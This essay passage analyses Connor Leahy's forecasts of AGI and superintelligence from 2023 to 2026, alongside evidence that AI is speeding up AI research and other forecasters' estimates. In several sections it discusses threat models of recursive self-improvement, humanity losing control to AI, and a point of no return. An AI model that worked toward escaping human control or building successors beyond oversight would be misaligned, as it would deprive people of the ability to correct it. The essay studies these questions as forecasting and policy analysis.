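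Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR, which took no payment for the work, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people saw its progress, because it was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

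The assessment is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but weaker evidence of how much. It supports Leahy's expectation of fast progress. However, progress can speed up without jumping abruptly, and doubling the pace falls far short of the explosion he fears.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it implied a much larger change in how quickly researchers could work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that overall progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally:

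R = √(L · C)

Here R is the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms, L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. If C doesn't change, doubling R requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. After allowing for easy ideas running out, Cotra guessed that AI was making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelve times.

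The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Her range of 2.5 to 3 makes sense if training compute contributes between half as much and as much to progress as algorithms do. On that assumption, under METR's lower estimate of 1.4, algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to rise about threefold before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That would still be a large change, but human researchers could much more plausibly be the bottleneck.

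Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A company's code output can evidently grow much faster than its rate of progress.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Some of the 2026 evidence could also point to a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared two months after its predecessor and had dramatic hacking abilities. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Mythos might mark an acceleration, but warned that it was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

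If progress leapt at Mythos and then returned to its old rate, it would look like a discontinuity but offer little support for a self-improvement loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the public models could be read this way, but he rejected that reading because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate. If he is right, the evidence supports a faster rate of progress rather than a one-time jump, which fits what Leahy said in 2026 better than the phase changes Leahy described in 2023.

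AI progress can also speed up without self-improvement, for example when a new type of model is developed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

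### Why the loop might not explode

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that recursive self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises his argument from a July 2026 interview, four months before METR published its assessment. In the older picture of self-improvement, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a program repeatedly rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Ord thinks today's version is a gradual loop involving thousands of researchers and AI systems, in which AI first takes over coding and simple experiments.

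Research may be held back by work other than coding. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, notice important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and Ord did not think AI had shown it could do these things. He made a similar point about mathematics, where proving a theorem is different from deciding which questions are interesting, or from inventing a field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Even if an AI had the full range of research skills, progress might flatten as the problems became more complex or research reached fundamental limits.

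Ord still considers an explosion credible. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that growth could be "really explosive" if AI research is mainly hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes and keep the ones that improve a score.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November tests of public models on some of these research skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found exponential gains in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Ord's view of where the bottleneck is, but they cannot show how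 long it will last.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will be better suited to AI research than Ord's argument implies. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) granted that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. But he argued that computers can check many results in AI research. An AI could try to lower a model's prediction error on text it has not seen, or to make the model learn an unfamiliar video game faster. Better learning methods also tend to work on tasks other than the ones they were designed for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

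One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is turning a vague idea of intelligence into a score that a model cannot game, and creating the training data. Patel replied with a study he had commissioned of training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

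This is a good answer to the part of Wu's objection about data. It is less convincing on choosing the score, since designing a useful evaluation is what the models failed to do for METR. Leahy's argument about scaling laws also poses some difficulty for Patel. If prediction error is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do, an AI may lower it very efficiently without producing important abilities, and may also produce abilities that nobody expected.

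Patel imagines AI producing as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress could be continuous and still leave people little time to respond. Ord also worries that five years of progress in one would deprive society of the weaker versions of a technology, from which it normally learns. Outsiders might have even less warning, because they see a company's models only when it releases them. If a company developed several generations of models between releases, the public would see a jump even if progress inside the company were smooth.

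## From probabilities to deadlines, 2024 to 2026

In the autumn of 2024 Leahy and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, a long online document arguing against the race to AGI. In its summary, they describe AI taking over more and more human tasks. Once it can do every task that a person can do on a computer, it is in effect an AGI and can do AI research as well as people can. It then "will quickly scale to superintelligence", and later to systems so powerful that the authors compare them to gods. They suspect there isn't enough time to solve the safety problems first, but the summary has no dates or percentages.

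It also departs from Leahy's view in January 2023 that AGI was still two to five major insights away. The co-authors write that progress is now "bottlenecked by resources, not insights". Leahy said he had probably not contributed the most to the document, but he took nearly the same position when he discussed it with Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, recorded the day before the US election of November 2024. He expected larger models, more data and ordinary engineering to be enough, although he also believed that far more efficient algorithms remained undiscovered.

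### A couple of years, then six months

In the interview Leahy defined AGI as *The Compendium* does, and expected superintelligence to follow it in "six months or less". He was vaguer about when AGI itself would arrive. He said a wise civilisation would spend generations on the deep problems of mathematics and philosophy, but that nobody would solve them in time, "since deadline is currently in the next couple of years".

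Leahy's defence of Conjecture's planning in 2022 had shown that a deadline is not quite a forecast, but he had attached a 30 per cent chance to that deadline. Now he gave no percentage, so a listener couldn't tell whether a couple of years was his median estimate or the earliest date he took seriously.

His six-month forecast depended on speed and copying. In June 2025 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that a system as clever as the best scientist and a thousand times faster could do two years of research in a day. Hagens pointed out that scientists also have to measure plankton. Leahy agreed, but said that AI research was an exception because AI is software. AI research is only a partial exception, since experiments need chips. If training a model takes three months, it won't take two hours just because the researcher thinks a thousand times faster. Six months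 would leave room for two training runs of that length, so his forecast holds only if two generations are enough or most of the improvement comes from changes that need less computing.

Docker had a different worry, that the last stretch before AGI might be the slowest. Some time earlier, at 18, he had decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy noted that Waymo's driverless cars already worked in San Francisco. He also asked Docker to imagine a quantity that doubles every two years and has reached 3 units out of 100 after a century. At the average pace so far, the rest would take more than 3,000 years, but with continued doubling it would take about ten. By the same reasoning, a half-finished technology is only one doubling away from completion.

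It is hard to know what doubles. Suppose an AI agent gets half its assignments right and an employer needs 999 out of 1,000. If the agent's failure rate halves every two years, which is also exponential improvement, it needs nine halvings, or 18 years, to reach that standard. Leahy also told Docker that no theory can establish how intelligent a system must be to drive a car, so he had no way to choose between this scenario and his own. His example is a good reason not to assume that a slow start means a slow finish, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

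He thought AGI was close partly because people weren't getting everything they could out of existing models. With the right scaffolding, his word for tooling, he thought a GPT-4-level model could become an AGI. He even thought a few dedicated and very lucky hackers might manage it with some laptops, consumer graphics cards and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, though he considered a huge training run at a large company a more likely route. The claim about GPT-4 is nearly impossible to refute, because any failed attempt can be blamed on the wrong tooling.

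Docker also asked why automation wasn't showing up in economic statistics. Leahy replied that GDP misses a great deal. Wikipedia adds nothing to GDP, for example, and an invention that makes writing vastly more plentiful and almost free may barely change it. He accepted that employment figures were clearer, but thought they had stayed steady because jobs change slowly and because employers pay people such as lawyers partly to take responsibility, which the law doesn't allow an AI to do. These points are reasonable, but they remove an outside check on his forecast, because if employment can look normal when AGI is two years away, normal employment isn't evidence against him.

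By the time he spoke to Hagens, Leahy was attributing the short timeline partly to other people. He said that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of the major AI companies expected AGI within the next couple of years, and that this seemed plausible. This is a vague forecast, since "plausible" could describe a 15 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one. He also thought the existing electricity grid could support AGI, though companies would probably want more power because it would be faster and more convenient.

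### What the 18 months refer to

The shortest timeline linked to Leahy comes from a German video by Everlast AI, *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"). Its full title includes, in quotation marks, the German for "We still have 18 months!" The video's description is more tentative, referring to possibly only 18 months until a point of no return.

Near the end of the interview, Leahy mentions 18 months as a possibility rather than a countdown. The interviewer asked whether recursive self-improvement would be the point of no return. Leahy answered that it probably would be if it was as fast as he expected, and that this was "quite possible within the next 18 months". If it turned out to be slow, he said, it wouldn't be over yet. The quotation is translated into English from the German, so the exact strength of "quite possible" is uncertain.

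Leahy's scenario requires self-improvement to begin within 18 months, to be fast and to be irreversible. He gave no percentages, but if, for illustration, those chances were 50, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming the one before, the probability of the whole scenario would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If the first chance were 80 per cent, the result would be about 45 per cent. "Quite possible" could describe either figure. Leahy was also talking about losing control of AI rather than about the arrival of AGI.

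The interview was probably recorded in mid-2026, so the 18 months run out around the end of 2027. Leahy talks about having shut down Conjecture, which he led until 2026, and about the US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, also in 2026. The interviewer mentions OpenAI's plans for "this fall". A website that hosts the transcript dates the video to 1 October 2025, which would end the 18 months in April 2027, but that date can't be right because it is earlier than the events Leahy discusses.

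Leahy came closer to giving a timeline earlier in the conversation. He told Everlast AI that most experts he speaks with think superintelligence, by which he meant AI more competent than all of humanity combined, is possible within five years. He added, "I think it's probably the earlier half." This most naturally means that he gave it at least even odds of arriving by about the end of 2028. But he may have meant only that if it arrives within five years, it will probably do so in the first half. In that case, an 80 per cent chance within five years could mean a chance as low as 40 per cent by the end of 2028.

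On the first reading, his timeline had become shorter. In January 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, by 2030 or 2035. He also told the interviewer that at 19 or 20, before GPT-2, he had expected AI to become a problem around 2040.

The only explicit probability Leahy gave in the interview was that the point of no return has already passed, so it can't be used as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The interviewer asked him to imagine that all AI development stopped at the level of Mythos and Fable, while the cost of running equally capable AI continued to halve each year. After five years, the same money would run 32 times as many copies. Leahy thought it might already be too late even with such a pause. Within one answer, he lowered his rough estimate of that probability from 30 to 40 per cent to 10 to 20, and then to "maybe 10%".

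In 2023 Leahy argued that investors had failed to notice how close AGI was. In 2026 he said that they now believed in it, and that a company like Anthropic could be worth trillions only if it achieved superintelligence and replaced workers. But investors may pay a high price for a small chance of an enormous return, so a high valuation doesn't show that they consider superintelligence likely, let alone imminent.

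### A cliff in the fog

At ControlAI, Leahy has been asking governments to ban superintelligence, which depends more on defining it than on predicting when it will arrive. Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, asked him how many parameters separate ordinary AI from superintelligence. Leahy said there is a line, but nobody knows where it is. He compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver can stop or go so slowly that the car could never fall off.

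Leahy would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, even if the attempt fails, and would regulate the steps that lead to it, especially AI systems that build other AI systems. ControlAI takes its definition of superintelligence from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy summarises the definition as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admits that this is broad and says he would be willing to refine it as scientists learn more.

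He had described the slow option to Docker in 2024. After each new model, everyone would shut down their chips until researchers understood every neuron in it, and then build the next one. He thought this would work but didn't claim it was realistic.

The fog comparison can justify stopping without a date because the decision depends on the danger of going a little further. A simple rule is to stop if:

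h · L > B

Here h is the chance that another year of development crosses the line, L is the loss if it does, and B is the benefit of that year's development. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, then under the rule development should stop once h exceeds 0.1 per cent. Someone who gave AGI only a 5 per cent chance over four and a half years would still put the yearly chance at about 1.1 per cent. If crossing the line meant building AGI, that person could support a ban even if they thought Leahy's timeline was much too short.

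But the rule still needs some estimate of h, since drivers don't stop indefinitely for fog on a flat road. To justify a ban, Leahy has to give some reason to think that the line could be close, which amounts to a rough timeline. If stopping would delay cures for major diseases, the benefit B is larger, and so is the risk worth accepting. Leahy would limit that delay by exempting systems such as AlphaFold, which he thinks are nowhere near superintelligence.

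Leahy also uses timing to argue that governments should act now. Beasley thought that politicians would ban superintelligence only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11. Leahy replied that 99 per cent of the political work has to happen before such an event, and that with superintelligence the event might come too late. He also told Everlast AI that taking a superintelligence off the market would not be enough, because it would be dangerous even on a private server. Governments therefore have to act before anyone builds one. If an international agreement took three years to negotiate and the point of no return was 18 months away, they would already be too late.

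A warning without a date is hard to score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Leahy's 30 per cent forecast from January 2023 will score 0.09 if AGI doesn't arrive in the window and 0.49 if it does. "Quite possible" can't be scored at all, and no number of years without a disaster would disprove a warning that there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

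It may also be hard to tell whether the point of no return has passed. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that takeoff would mostly be confusing, with strange events in politics and markets, and new technologies of unclear origin. He said most people would notice nothing wrong until the end. He told Everlast AI that humans might survive for another 20 years after losing control. People still being alive and confused in 2028 would therefore not show whether he had been right about the 18 months.

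A safety warning can be useful without a date. An engineer who finds that a bridge is too weak doesn't have to predict which lorry will bring it down. But the engineer can show a load calculation, and Leahy himself says no such calculation exists for AI. The lack of one is a reason for caution, but it also makes his estimate of the danger harder to check. A better test would be whether an intermediate event happens, such as an AI system designing and training a better successor without human help by the end of 2027.

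### Leahy among the forecasters of late 2026

Several other people gave probabilities in late 2026, but for different events. Paul Christiano gave one for superintelligence that could topple governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, each gave one for an intelligence explosion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave one for "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. The last column below shows each forecast as a yearly chance, assuming that the chance stays constant.

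| Forecaster | Event | Time allowed | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% | 62% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could topple governments | Within a year | 1 in 3 | 33% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50% | Over 28% |
| Leahy | Superintelligence | By about the end of 2028 | "Probably", taken as 50% | 24% |
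| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | 10% |

Legg gives the highest probability, but the event he forecasts is also the easiest to reach. Someone who expects human-level AI soon and a slow takeoff afterwards could accept both his 65 per cent and Erdil's 20 per cent. Christiano's event is closer to Leahy's, and he gives it a higher yearly chance than Leahy does if "probably" means about 50 per cent. By late 2026, Leahy's timeline was no longer unusually short among people who follow the subject closely.

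He overstated expert agreement, though, when he told Everlast AI that few experts expect superintelligence to take more than ten years. Experts still disagree substantially about the longer term. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, denies that the AI companies can build superintelligence, so he has no date for the table. The fog comparison doesn't address his objection, because it assumes that there is a cliff ahead. Leahy's better reply is the argument he gave Docker in 2024, that general intelligence consists of many smaller tasks and AI is improving at all of them. This argument works only if the companies' methods can learn every essential task, and Leahy offered the general trend as evidence rather than a proof.
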